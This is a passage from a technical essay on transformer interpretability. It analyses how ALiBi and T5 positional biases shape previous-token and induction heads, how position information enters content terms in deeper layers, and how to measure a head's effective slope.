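With the denominators fixed, the six slowly decaying heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) produce a weighted sum over the preceding tokens. Gibson also replaced their kernels with a single median kernel. Each vocabulary token then contributes a fixed amount, weighted by the kernel according to distance, to the input of each neuron in the first layer's MLP. Gibson called a neuron sensitive to context if its 20th-largest contribution exceeded a threshold, and looked at which tokens contributed most.

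Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "favour", "Labour" and "BBC" raise its input, while "color", "defense" and "Texas" lower it. The neuron wasn't active on the calibration text, so the method found it without an example of what it responds to. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious texts or programming code.

To test the method, Gibson put "the" at each position of a text in turn, ran the model and measured what the six heads contributed to each neuron. Over 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between the predicted and measured contributions was 0.95, and the median share of unexplained variance was 14%. With a correlation of 0.95, the best linear fit to the predictions would leave only about 10% unexplained, so some of the error is probably systematic. For example, the method consistently underestimated the contribution to a religion neuron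 on text from the Bible, which has an unusual share of stop words.

This is good evidence that the weighted sum describes what the six heads do when the query is "the". It is weaker evidence about when a neuron fires, because the neuron also receives input from the other heads and the current token. The topic labels are less certain still, because Gibson had DeepSeek-R1 assign them from the lists of tokens. Gibson also told the model to drop neurons that looked incoherent or offensive, so the published list makes the neurons look more coherent than they are.

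### Which approximations become exact

Gibson notes that T5 and ALiBi models would be far easier to handle, because the split needs no approximation of layer normalisation. The positional kernel is then the softmax of the biases. Across all the steps, an additive bias removes some of the approximations but not all.

| Step in GPT-2 Small | With an additive bias |
|---|---|
| The key is a token part plus a position part | Exact |
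| The kernel depends mostly on distance | Exact before rescaling, and only on distance |
| A token's value vector is nearly the same at every position | Exact |
| Six heads share one kernel | Usually a poor fit, since heads have different slopes or bucket values |
| The denominators match those of the calibration text | Still approximate |
| The layer norm before the MLP has a scale set by the query token and its position | Still approximate |

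The 5% error in the attention patterns would disappear. The shared kernel is only a convenience, so in an ALiBi model the analyst could give each head its own kernel and add up the contributions. The denominators can also be exact for a single known text, because the token-pair table and the slope give the full row sum. The analyst needs the calibration text only to make predictions about texts they don't have.

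## Previous-token and induction heads under a distance bias

T5's learned biases can favour the previous token, but ALiBi's bias is always highest at distance 0, the current token. An ALiBi head therefore relies on the content term to shift attention to the previous token, and the slope limits how much the content term can do so.

### The limit on picking out a distance

In a long text with equal content terms, a head with slope m puts a share of (1 − e^(−m)) × e^(−md) of its attention on the key at distance d. At distance 1, this share peaks at 0.25, when the slope is log 2, or 0.693. The steepest slope in a 16-head layer, 0.707, is close to that value, but the query's own token still gets twice as much attention as the one before it. At distance 2, the largest possible share is 0.15.

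The content term can help a head attend to the previous token by lowering the score of the query's own token. In a first-layer head, the diagonal of the token-pair table holds the content term for each token attending to itself. If the diagonal is strongly negative and all other entries are equal, the head puts little attention on the query's own token, and the bias favours the nearest remaining token. The next table shows the attention distribution at a slope of 0.707.

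| Suppression of the query's own token | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 nats | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 5 nats | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| complete | 0 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Two nats of suppression produce most of the gain, and going beyond five nats adds almost nothing. Because the slope is fixed, the odds between distances 1 and 2 stay at e^0.707, or 2.03 to 1.

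By making the head prefer some tokens to others, training can raise attention to the previous token above this limit on some texts, but no choice of first-layer weights does so on all of them. In any set of tokens other than the query's own, the one with the lowest content term, when placed at distance 1, gets no more attention than it would if all the content terms were equal, which is 0.51 in a long text.

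The limit is slightly higher in models with more heads per layer, because their steepest slope is steeper. It is 0.57 with 32 heads and 0.62 in the largest BLOOM model. The usual schedule keeps every slope below 1, so the limit stays below 1 − 1/e, about 0.63.

### What suppression costs

The content term in the first layer is the same for every copy of a token, so a head that suppresses the query's own token also suppresses its earlier copies. In "a very very good dog", the token before the second "very" is also "very", so the head suppresses both. If the suppression is complete, "a" gets most of the attention and the head records the wrong predecessor. Doubled words are rare in English prose, but repeated digits and spaces are common in numbers and code.

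Suppression also makes the head less precise, because the token-pair table has rank at most 64 in a head of that width. The diagonal entries of a rank-r matrix add up to at most √r times its Frobenius norm. So if every token's score for itself is s nats below its row's average, the scores for other tokens must vary by a root mean square of at least about s/√r nats, which is s/8 for rank 64.

Suppressing every token by 5 nats therefore adds variation of about 0.6 nats among the other keys. The bias separates neighbouring distances by only 0.707 nats, so this variation will often rank the key at distance 2 above the key at distance 1. A trained head can reduce the problem by suppressing common tokens well and rare ones badly, because the bound weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while some tokens appear more often than others in real text.

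### A copying test with one head

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, tested how well a single head can select the token at a fixed distance. Their model had one layer with one head of width 64 and no MLP. Given a random sequence drawn from a vocabulary of 20 tokens, it had to output the token a fixed number of places before the last one. They trained it on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to 48.

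With ALiBi, the model was about 97% accurate at distance 1, regardless of sequence length. At distance 2, it was only 11% to 13% accurate, compared with 5% for guessing, and it put most of its attention on distance 1. A T5-style learned bias could select any distance, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 44% on longer sequences. A rotary model stayed at 100% for distance 2 on longer sequences, but fell from 100% to 83% at distance 1, well below ALiBi.

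The paper doesn't state ALiBi's slope. The usual formula gives 1/256 for a layer with one head, but that cannot be the slope here, since the bias would barely distinguish one token from the next. The actual slope must have been considerably steeper than even 0.25. At 0.25, a token that appears at both distances 2 and 3 gets more total weight than the previous token. The same is true of five other pairs of distances, and these repeats would make the model wrong about a fifth of the time.

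A head can get 97% of answers right with only about half of its attention on the correct token, because the model outputs whichever token has the most weight in the mixture. With complete suppression, it would still fail whenever the last two tokens were the same, which happens in one in 20 sequences.

A milder suppression avoids even this error. With a slope of 0.707 and a suppression of 1.2 nats on the query's own token, that token has a weight of 0.30 before normalisation and a different token at distance 1 has 0.49, so the previous token wins. If the two tokens are the same, both are suppressed, but their weights still add up to 0.45, against 0.24 for the token at distance 2, so the answer is still right. The reported 97% fits neither case exactly. Measuring accuracy separately on sequences that end in a doubled token would show how strongly the trained head suppresses its own token.

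Suppression may also explain why ALiBi did better than chance at distance 2. When the last two tokens are the same, a head that suppresses both attends mainly to distance 2, which is the right answer. In another 5% or so of sequences, the tokens at distances 1 and 2 are the same. Together, these coincidences would give an accuracy of about 10%.

Singh and colleagues attribute the T5-style model's decline to the single bias value that all distant keys share. If that value covers distances of 15 or more, it applies to 33 of the 48 keys in the longest test. In training, only sequences of exactly 16 tokens have a key that far back, so there was little pressure to make the value very low. ALiBi keeps lowering the logits as distance grows, which is why its accuracy at distance 1 didn't depend on length.

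#### Self-suppression in a rotary head

The rotary model seems to have solved distance 1 much as an ALiBi head would. Singh and colleagues separated position from content by averaging the queries and keys over all tokens, then calculated how the resulting score depends on distance. This score peaked at the correct distance for models trained on distances 2 and 3, but at distance 0 for the model trained on distance 1.

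Yet the trained head gave most of its attention to distance 1 in every run and at every length, so the content must have lowered the current token's score. The paper attributes this to a correlation between a token's own query and key, and it excludes distance 1 from its main account of how rotary heads select a distance. Self-suppression therefore occurs in rotary heads as well as ALiBi heads, though rotary heads need it less because they can also move the peak.

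The rotary model also solved a task that no single head with an additive bias could do reliably. The last token signalled whether to copy from distance 1 or distance 3, and the model always copied correctly at the training lengths. With an additive bias, the signal can change which tokens the head prefers, but not which distance. If one signal makes the head attend to distance 1 for both orders of two given tokens, the bias must favour distance 1, so no other signal can make the head attend to distance 3 for both orders.

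#### Several heads together

The limit applies to a single head. Heads in the same layer add their outputs, and one head can write the negative of what another writes. For example, if two heads with slopes of 0.707 and 0.5 completely suppress their own token, the layer can subtract 1.05 times the second head's output from the first's.

| Distance | Slope 0.707 | Slope 0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
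| 1 | 0.507 | 0.393 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.123 | 0.145 | −0.028 |
| 4 | 0.061 | 0.088 | −0.031 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.053 | −0.026 |

Distance 2 contributes nothing to the difference, and the previous token counts about three times as much as any other. The signal is weak, but larger value vectors can compensate. A layer could therefore pick out a distance more sharply than any of its heads, and an analyst who examined each head separately would miss it. Singh and colleagues' ALiBi model had only one head, so it could not have used this method.

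### A two-layer induction circuit

An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. For example, a text might mention "Ada Brown" once and then "Ada" again 300 tokens later, where each word is one token. To predict "Brown", the model has to find the token that followed the earlier "Ada".

In the first layer, a head with a slope of 0.707 suppresses the current token and copies the earlier ones. At "Brown", its output gives "Ada" a weight of 0.51 and the tokens before it smaller weights. The head writes this output into directions of the residual stream that the token embeddings don't use, so later layers can distinguish "this token is Ada" from "the previous token was Ada".

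In the second layer, W_Q reads the current token's identity and W_K reads the directions that hold the previous token's identity. The content term is then s times the share of "Ada" in the copied mixture, where s is the score for a perfect match. With s = 20 nats, "Brown" gets 10.1. The next token gets 5.0, because "Ada" is two positions back and has a share of 0.25, and the token after that gets 2.5.

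The second layer can therefore compensate for much of the blur in the first. No first-layer weights can give the previous token more than 0.51 of the attention on every text, but the second layer multiplies the attention shares by s, so the difference of 0.26 between the right token and its neighbour becomes 5.1 nats. Larger second-layer weights would widen the gap. But with a first-layer slope of 0.031, the shares at distances 1 and 2 are 0.0308 and 0.0298, and a 5-nat gap would need an s of more than 5,000. Previous-token heads of this kind should therefore have steep slopes.

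The head in the second layer, by contrast, needs a small slope. At a slope of 1/256, the distance penalty lowers the logit for "Brown" by 1.2 nats, to 9.0. If the other keys have no content advantage, their unnormalised weights add up to less than 257 in a text of any length. The weight of "Brown" is about 7,800, so it gets about 96% of the attention. At a slope of 0.707, the penalty would be 212 nats, and "Brown" would get almost no attention.

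#### Doing without suppression

The circuit can also work if the first-layer head doesn't suppress its own token. The head's output at "Brown" is then 0.51 parts "Brown" and 0.25 parts "Ada". The residual stream at this position also contains the embedding of "Brown", so W_K in the second layer can subtract 0.51 times that embedding from the head's output. This leaves "Ada" with a share of 0.25 at "Brown" and 0.12 at the next token. The gap between these two shares is about half as large as before, and doubling s makes up for the difference.

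This version also handles doubled tokens. At the second "very" in "very very", the mixture is 0.76 "very", and the subtraction correctly leaves 0.25. The subtraction is exact only if all content terms in the first layer are equal and the text is long enough for the row sum to converge.

A strongly negative diagonal in the token-pair table of a steep head is good evidence of self-suppression, and an analyst can check the diagonal in BLOOM with one dot product per token. But its absence doesn't rule out a previous-token head. To do that, the analyst would also have to look at how later layers use the head's output.

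### Distant matches and competing matches

The slope of an induction head also determines how strong a match has to be at each distance. In a long text where all other keys have equal content terms, a match at distance d needs a content advantage of about

md − log(1 − e^(−m))

to get half the attention. The first part cancels the penalty for distance, and the second outweighs all the other keys together. The last column of the table compares two equally good matches, at distances 50 and 300.

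| Slope | Nats needed at distance 5 | At distance 50 | At distance 300 | Odds of the nearer match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.707 | 4.2 | 36.0 | 212.8 | about 10^77 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 14.0 | 76.5 | about 10^27 to 1 |
| 0.031 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 12.9 | about 2,500 to 1 |
| 0.0039 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 2.7 to 1 |

A gentle slope can be a disadvantage for nearby matches, because the bias hardly lowers the scores of the many keys farther back. At distance 5, the gentlest head needs the largest content advantage. The slope that needs the smallest content advantage at distance d is log(1 + 1/d), or roughly 1/d. For matches 50 tokens back this is 0.02, close to the slope of the eleventh head in a 16-head layer. For matches 256 or more tokens back, the gentlest head in the layer needs the smallest content advantage.

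This implies that in trained ALiBi models, heads that attend directly to matches hundreds of tokens back should have gentle slopes, unless their content terms are very large. The prediction doesn't cover information passed along through several layers, which is evidently how Schröder and colleagues' steep-slope models handled the passkey.

Schröder and colleagues' needle-in-a-haystack results fit the prediction, though finding a secret code takes more than induction. They also caution that their findings in small models may not hold in larger ones.

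#### Recent matches and frequent matches

The last column of the table is calculated from the 250-token gap between the two matches. At a slope of 1/256, the gap lowers the older match's score by 0.98 nats relative to the newer one's, and at 0.707 it lowers it by 177. If the text has "Ada Brown" at distance 300 and "Ada Jones" at distance 50, the steepest head gives "Brown" almost no attention, while the gentlest gives it 27% of the attention that the two matches share, so both names can still affect the prediction.

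If "Ada Brown" occurs three times at around distance 300, the three copies outweigh the single, more recent "Jones" by 1.1 to 1 in the gentlest head. In a head with a slope of 0.031, "Jones" outweighs them by more than 800 to 1. A gentle head can therefore reflect how often each continuation has occurred, while a steeper head mostly reflects the most recent one.

These odds assume that the content terms of the matches are equal, which the two-layer circuit doesn't guarantee. With s = 20, a difference of 0.05 in the share of "Ada" that the first layer copied makes the content terms differ by 1 nat, enough to cancel the preference for the nearer match in the head with the gentlest slope. Differences of this size hardly matter in the steeper heads.

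Saanum (2025) found that a group of induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a rotary model, differ in which earlier matches they attend to. Saanum argues that in-context learning, a model's use of patterns in the prompt without further training, may require more than attending equally to everything that followed an earlier copy of the current token. The different slopes in an ALiBi layer would also make its heads vary, but only in how strongly they favour recent matches. An ALiBi head would favour the oldest match only if its content terms overcame the bias.

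A T5 decoder head adds the same bias to any two matches in the last distance bucket. Matches at distances 50 and 300 fall in different buckets, so the head can learn to prefer either one.

### A proof that uses an additive bias

A bias that doesn't depend on the tokens also makes training easier to analyze mathematically. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) use such a bias to prove that training can produce a generalized induction head. Their data are random sequences in which each token depends on its parents, the tokens at a few fixed distances before it. The rule linking a token to its parents changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to infer it from earlier examples in the same sequence.

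The model has two attention layers with an MLP between them. In the first layer, attention scores depend only on distance, not on content. Each head has one learned bias for every distance from 1 to M, and a mask blocks the current token and everything beyond M. The second layer has a single head with no positional bias. It compares features of the most recent tokens with the same features at earlier positions and multiplies the similarity by one learned number, a.

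In the proof, the model's parts train one at a time. The MLP trains first and learns which distances to use. It selects the set of distances that is most informative about the next token, with a penalty for large sets because a long pattern rarely recurs exactly. This set can leave out some parents, but if there is only one parent, the set is always correct. Then the biases train until each selected head attends to only one distance. Finally, *a* grows, which concentrates the second layer's attention on positions where the selected tokens match.

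The main theorem shows that the MLP's choice comes to dominate exponentially fast, the first-layer heads' attention concentrates at a polynomial rate, and a's growth soon becomes slow. For long sequences, the trained model differs from an ideal induction rule by at most a constant times L^(−1/8), where L is the sequence length. The ideal rule finds every earlier position with the same selected tokens before it and averages the tokens at those positions. With one parent at distance 1, this is an ordinary induction head.

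The theorem also assumes that every token keeps at least some minimum probability whatever its parents are, and that a starts close to zero. Each first-layer head must start with its bias at one distance above its other biases by a certain margin, and this distance must be different for each head. Chen and colleagues describe this as slightly breaking the symmetry between heads, but their formula requires a large margin. For three heads and a window of three tokens, the margin is at least 5.1 nats even in the most favourable case, so each head starts with about 99% of its attention on the distance with its largest bias.

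The theorem therefore explains how heads that are already almost perfect copiers become perfect and how the rest of the model learns to use them, but not how a head with no initial preference would come to specialize in distance 1. Chen and colleagues also ran simulations with three heads, 100 tokens and parents at distances 1 and 2. The heads assigned to those distances became copiers, while the third stayed close to its initial values. They saw similar convergence when they trained the whole model at once.

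The result covers ALiBi even less than it does T5. Its model masks the current token, so no head needs to suppress attention to it, and the learned biases can pick out any distance in the window. A first layer with ALiBi's fixed slopes could not meet the assumption about starting weights, because even with the current token masked, the steepest of 16 heads gives distance 1 only about half of its attention. In the second layer, ALiBi would replace the plain average over matches with one that weights each match by e^(−md), where m is the head's slope and d is the distance to the match.

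### Measurements in trained models

Researchers usually identify induction heads with a prefix-matching score. They give the model a repeated random sequence and measure how much attention each token gives to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) applies this test to Llama-3-8B, a rotary model, and averages the score over five sequences. About 3% of the model's heads score 0.3 or more, and the highest scores reach 0.98.

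Other studies have measured which layers contain induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that they form in the last layer of small attention-only models and mostly in the second-to-last layer of five- and six-layer models with MLPs. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most are in the first half of the layers. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that the top 2% of heads by induction score are in the early-middle layers across twelve models, including several Pythia models.

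There seem to be no published induction scores for BLOOM, MPT or Falcon-RW, so the prediction about gentle slopes remains untested. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026), the closest study, classifies every head in four BLOOM models by the share of its attention on the first token and how widely it spreads its attention. Neither measure detects matching.

That study finds that many of the gentle heads attend mostly to the first token. They could still be induction heads, because an induction head's attention has to go somewhere when there are no repeated tokens. A working induction head could therefore appear inactive on a text with few repetitions.

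BLOOM-560M would be a convenient model for the missing test, because an analyst could compare heads with 16 different slopes at the same depth. The result would depend on the length of the repeated sequence. If a sequence of 51 random tokens repeats, each match is 50 tokens back, and with 301 tokens it is 300 back. A head with a slope of 0.25 and a content advantage of 20 nats would score close to 1 on the shorter sequence and close to 0 on the longer one. A test with only a short sequence could therefore find induction heads at fairly steep slopes without showing whether they can match over long distances.

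## How position gets into the content term in deeper layers

In the first layer of an ALiBi or T5 model, the content term for two given tokens is the same at every distance. From the second layer on, the residual stream includes the outputs of first-layer heads, which depend on where the tokens are in the text, so the content term can also rise or fall with distance. The attention logit is still the content term plus a bias that the analyst knows exactly, but a small ALiBi slope such as 1/256 no longer guarantees that the head treats near and distant tokens almost alike.

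### How one layer leaves position in the residual stream

The simplest way for position to get into the content term is through the causal mask and the first token. Suppose every text starts with a special token that occurs nowhere else, and a first-layer head has no bias and the same content term for every key. At the t-th token, the causal mask leaves t keys, so each gets a weight of 1/t. The head's output therefore contains the first token's value vector scaled by 1/t, and later layers can compute t from that.

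An ALiBi head gives the same kind of signal over a shorter range. The table shows the head's attention weight on the first token when all content terms are equal.

| Query | No bias | Slope 0.0039 | Slope 0.031 | Slope 0.707 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th token | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.087 | 0.0009 |
| 100th token | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.0015 | effectively 0 |
| 1,000th token | 0.001 | 0.00008 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

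The gentlest head leaves a usable record of position for hundreds of tokens, while the steepest only marks the first few.

Position can also get in without the special token. With equal attention weights, the head's output at the t-th token is an average of t value vectors. If these are random and independent with a mean of zero, the average has 1/t of the variance of a single vector. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a probe could read positions from an untrained causal transformer with random weights and random input vectors, and that the probe did better the more layers the model had. The architecture alone therefore provides some position information.

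Averages at nearby positions also resemble each other because they include mostly the same tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes this similarity as the source of position information. With random value vectors and equal weights, the cosine similarity between the averages at the s-th and t-th tokens is √(s/t), where s < t. It is 0.995 for tokens 99 and 100, and 0.5 for tokens 25 and 100. A second-layer head that compares these averages will favour nearby keys.

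The effect depends on layer normalisation. Without it, the earlier averages are longer vectors, and their extra length exactly offsets their lower similarity. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) report in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that Kim and colleagues (2026) prove, for a simplified model, that layer normalisation favours recent tokens in second-layer attention scores.

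In an ALiBi model, the bias of a first-layer head determines how much its weighted averages of value vectors overlap between positions. For random value vectors in a long text, the similarity between the head's outputs at two positions d tokens apart is e^(−md), where m is the head's ALiBi slope. This is the head's own positional kernel, so its bias can reappear in the content term of a second-layer head.

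Suppose a second-layer head compares the outputs of a first-layer head whose slope is 0.031, and a perfect match scores 10 nats. The content term is then 10 at distance 0, 7.3 at distance 10, 2.1 at distance 50 and 0.4 at distance 100. If the second-layer head has a slope of 1/256, its own bias lowers the logit by only 0.39 nats over those 100 tokens, while the content term falls by 9.6. The second-layer head is therefore local, although an analyst would expect it to be long-range from its slope alone.

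### Language models with no position signal

If the causal mask supplies position information, a model should not need another source. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* by training otherwise identical models with and without a position encoding. The table gives the models' perplexities.

| Position encoding | WikiText-103, 247 million parameters | The Pile, 1.3 billion parameters |
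|---|---|---|
| None | 20.97 | 13.10 |
| Learned embeddings | 20.42 | 13.05 |
| Sinusoidal embeddings | 20.16 | 12.93 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 12.51 |

The models without a position encoding perform worst, but not by much. On the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, their gap to ALiBi shrinks from 2.21 in a model with 125 million parameters to 0.59 in the largest model. In the largest model, the gap grows with training sequence length, from 0.33 at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048.

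Haviv and colleagues then trained a small network to predict each token's position, from 0 to 1,023, from the residual stream. On the model without a position encoding, this probe did no better than chance in the first layer, was fairly accurate within four layers, and by the middle layers did about as well as on the model with learned position embeddings. Its predictions were more precise near the start of the text, as expected if the signal is something like 1/t, which changes less and less from one token to the next.

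The probe also recovered less position information from the ALiBi model than from the one without a position encoding. This fits the earlier table, since most ALiBi heads stop attending to the first token within a short distance. Absolute position may also be less useful to a model with a built-in distance penalty. A probe shows only that the information is present, not that any head uses it.

In another test, Haviv and colleagues shuffled all the tokens before a randomly chosen one. The model's average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11, which shows that the model relies heavily on word order but not that it uses absolute positions. They also trained models that fill in masked words and have no causal mask. Without a position encoding, such a model reached a perplexity of 147, compared with about 4 for models with one. This is strong evidence that the causal mask is the source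 of the position information.

*Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) confirms the main result with a 1.1-billion-parameter model that has no position encoding but performs about as well as one with rotary encoding within its training length of 2,048 tokens. But *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) reports that models of this kind do poorly on an induction task, even after an extensive search of training settings. Position information from the causal mask may be good enough for most next-token predictions but too imprecise for tasks that depend on exact neighbours.

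### A content term that works like ALiBi

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that a head can compute a distance penalty entirely within its content term. Their construction takes two layers:

1. Every token embedding has a 1 in its first coordinate. Only the start token has a 1 in its second coordinate.
2. A first-layer head has the same key for every token, so it attends equally to all of them. Its value matrix reads the second coordinate, and the head writes 1/t into the third.
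3. The first layer's MLP turns 1/t into t.
4. In the second layer, the first two numbers of the query at position t are (1, −t), and those of the key at position i are (i, 1).

The dot product of these two pairs is i − t, or minus the distance. For a query at position 5, the dot products with the five keys are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. This is ALiBi with a slope of 1, apart from the usual scaling. The remaining coordinates can still compare content.

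Scaling the two numbers in the query gives any other slope, and flipping their signs makes the content term grow with distance. In an ALiBi model, a deeper head could strengthen, weaken or cancel its own fixed bias this way. The first-layer head would need a gentle slope so that its weight on the first token still carries position information far into the text.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* also points out that a model whose only positional information is 1/t can do less with position than one with absolute embeddings.

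To see what training finds, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 12 layers of 12 heads on ten tasks such as copying, sorting and addition. Some models had no position encoding, and the others used absolute embeddings, rotary encoding, ALiBi or T5's bias. For each layer, they compared the attention distributions of every head in one model with those of every head in another and recorded the distance between the most similar pair. By this measure, the model without a position encoding was most like the T5 model and least like the models with absolute embeddings or rotary encoding.

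Taking only the most similar of 144 pairs is a lenient test, because two layers would look alike if just one head in each spread its attention evenly, whatever the other 11 heads did. The finding is also supported by a comparison on addition problems with written-out steps. Averaged over all heads and layers, both models attended mostly to tokens that were either close or far away, while ALiBi attended mostly to close ones. But similar attention patterns can come from different calculations, so neither comparison shows that the content terms in the model without an encoding contain anything like T5's table.

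Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters on code, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. One had no position encoding, one used ALiBi and one used rotary encoding. On files of 1,500 to 1,750 tokens, their perplexities with 1,024 tokens of context were close, at 2.19, 2.23 and 2.15 respectively. With 1,400 tokens of context, they were 2.12, 2.31 and 252. A model whose content terms have to supply all the position information can thus do well even somewhat beyond its training length.

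### Early tokens and recent tokens over many layers

So far, position has come from a single earlier layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the Wu who proposed AT5) analyzes what happens over many layers. The paper multiplies the attention matrices of all layers together. The product gives each original token's share of the final mixture at a given position, counting every route through intermediate tokens.

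Their first theorem is that with a causal mask and no position encoding, this share converges to 1 for the first token as the number of layers grows. The first token has the most routes to every later position. Its information dilutes information from later tokens, and no layer can undo this. If each position attends equally to all permitted keys, the first token's share at the tenth position is 0.10 after one layer, 0.29 after two, 0.51 after three and 0.69 after four.

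ALiBi works against this. A later theorem in the same paper covers its distance penalty. The share of a token at distance d after t + 1 layers is then proportional, within constant factors, to

C(t + d, d) × e^(−md)

where the binomial coefficient C(t + d, d) counts the routes. The penalty falls with distance while the number of routes rises, and the share is highest at a distance of about t / (e^m − 1). With equal content terms, each layer moves a random step back through the text, and the average step is 1 / (e^m − 1) tokens long. That is about 1 token at a slope of 0.707 and 32 tokens at a slope of 0.031. If every head in a 24-layer model had the same slope, the peak would be about 22 tokens back in the first case and 725 in the second. In a shorter text, the steps would run out at the first token.

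The peak is exact only when the content terms are equal. If the content terms in each layer span 5 nats, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than e^10 for one layer and more than e^240 for 24 layers. The theorem therefore describes a tendency of the architecture rather than the behaviour of a particular trained model.

Wu and colleagues tested the tendency on small attention-only networks with one head per layer. The input was eight items, each followed by its label, and then a query item. The network had to give the label of the item that matched the query. In training, the match was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions. In testing, deeper networks did better when the match came early, whatever the position encoding. An ALiBi-style penalty with a slope of 0.8 shifted the preference towards recent items more than rotary encoding did.

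Wu and colleagues also dispute that a causal mask simulates a position encoding. When the match in training was always either the first or the last item, a two-layer network with only the mask learned to favour the first but not the last. Networks with sinusoidal or rotary encoding learned both. But this isn't a fair test of Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction, because Wu and colleagues' network lacked the special start token and the MLP between the two attention layers that the construction needs.

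#### Adding the residual connection

The residual stream carries each token's own vector forward, which is partly why real models don't put nearly all their information in the first token. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) includes this in the calculation by having attention supply a fixed share α of each layer's output. The last token then keeps a direct share of (1 − α)^H after H layers. With α = 0.1 and 24 layers, that share is about 0.08, which is about 20 times what each token would get if all the tokens in a 256-token text counted equally. This direct share and the advantage of the first tokens together produce a U-shaped curve in which the middle of the text counts least.

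With a fixed α, the direct share still eventually shrinks to zero. Herasimchyk and colleagues let the share vary from layer to layer, and prove that the mixture converges to the first token if and only if the shares sum to infinity.

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) find that the importance of recent positions grows with depth while that of early ones fades. They studied GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, none of which uses ALiBi. This finding need not contradict the picture here, because they measure how much the prediction depends on the residual stream at each position in a given layer. In the last layer, the prediction comes from the final position alone, so all the measured importance must fall on that position, even though information from early tokens may already have moved into its stream.

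The mask, the residual connection and the slopes of many earlier heads can all make the content term in a deep layer vary with distance.

### Measuring a head's effective slope

To check whether this happens in a particular head, the analyst can run the model on many texts and record the head's content terms after the division by √d (where d is the vectors' dimension) but before the code adds the bias. The analyst then averages these terms by distance and fits a straight line. If the line rises by g nats per token of distance, the head's effective slope is m − g.

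Adding a constant to every content term of one query has no effect on the attention, so the analyst should subtract each row's mean first. Every row must then cover the same distances, for example 1 to 500 for queries from the 501st token on. If the rows instead run back to the start of the text, the means for later queries are taken over longer distances. With queries spread evenly over the text, the fitted line would then have only three quarters of the slope of a real linear trend. The analyst should also leave out the query's own token and the first token of the text, since heads often attend to both differently from the rest.

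#### A trend that cancels the slope

In a 16-head layer, the twelfth head has a slope of 1/64, or 0.0156. If its content term rises by 0.02 nats per token of distance, the effective slope is −0.0044, so the logit increases slightly with distance.

| Distance | Bias | Content trend | Total | Relative weight from bias alone | Relative weight from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.16 | +0.2 | +0.04 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
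| 100 | −1.56 | +2.0 | +0.44 | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| 300 | −4.69 | +6.0 | +1.31 | 0.009 | 3.72 |

The last two columns compare each key with one at distance 0. An analyst who looked only at the slope would expect the nearest 44 tokens to get half of the attention. If the content trend is included and the keys don't differ in any other way, those tokens get about 0.3% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens. The same trend would hardly matter in the steepest head, where it only lowers the effective slope from 0.707 to 0.687.

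A trend of this size is unlikely to continue for long, since it would add up to 40 nats over 2,000 tokens. If it stopped at distance 300, the bias would start to lower the total again, bringing it back to zero at distance 384. An effective slope is therefore valid only over the fitted distances. The analyst should also plot the averages, because a straight line is a poor fit to a curve like the 10 × e^(−0.031d) from the earlier example.

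#### What the average leaves out

A head's content terms can be higher at short distances even if it uses no position information, because nearby words tend to be about the same subject and the head may match related words. One control is to repeat the measurement on texts with their words in random order. Any trend with distance that remains must come from position. First-layer heads are a good check on the method, because their trend on shuffled texts has to be zero.

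Averages also hide rare but strong matches. The softmax takes the exponential of each content term, so a few high ones count for more than many average ones. If the content terms at each distance follow a normal distribution, the effect is the same as adding half their variance to their mean. With a standard deviation of 1 nat among close keys and 2 among distant ones, the distant keys gain 1.5 nats over the close ones, which the fitted line leaves out. At a slope of 0.0156, that offsets 96 tokens of distance. In an extreme case, an induction head's content term may show no average trend even though the head attends strongly to single tokens far back.

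### Changing the bias in one head

The fitted line describes a correlation, so it is worth testing by intervention. The analyst can set one head's bias slope to zero in one layer and run the model again. If the code computes the biases once for all layers, the analyst has to make a separate copy for that layer.

An analyst can test whether a head's content term favours close tokens by removing the bias, keeping the input the same, and checking where the head attends. If it still attends mostly to close tokens, its content term must favour them. If its attention spreads over the whole text, the bias was keeping it local. The change in the head's log-odds adds no information, because with the same input it always equals the bias that the analyst removed.

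Neither result shows where a trend in the content term comes from. To test whether it depends on the biases in earlier heads, the analyst can remove those biases and repeat the fit in the later head. If the trend disappears, it depended on them, though possibly indirectly.

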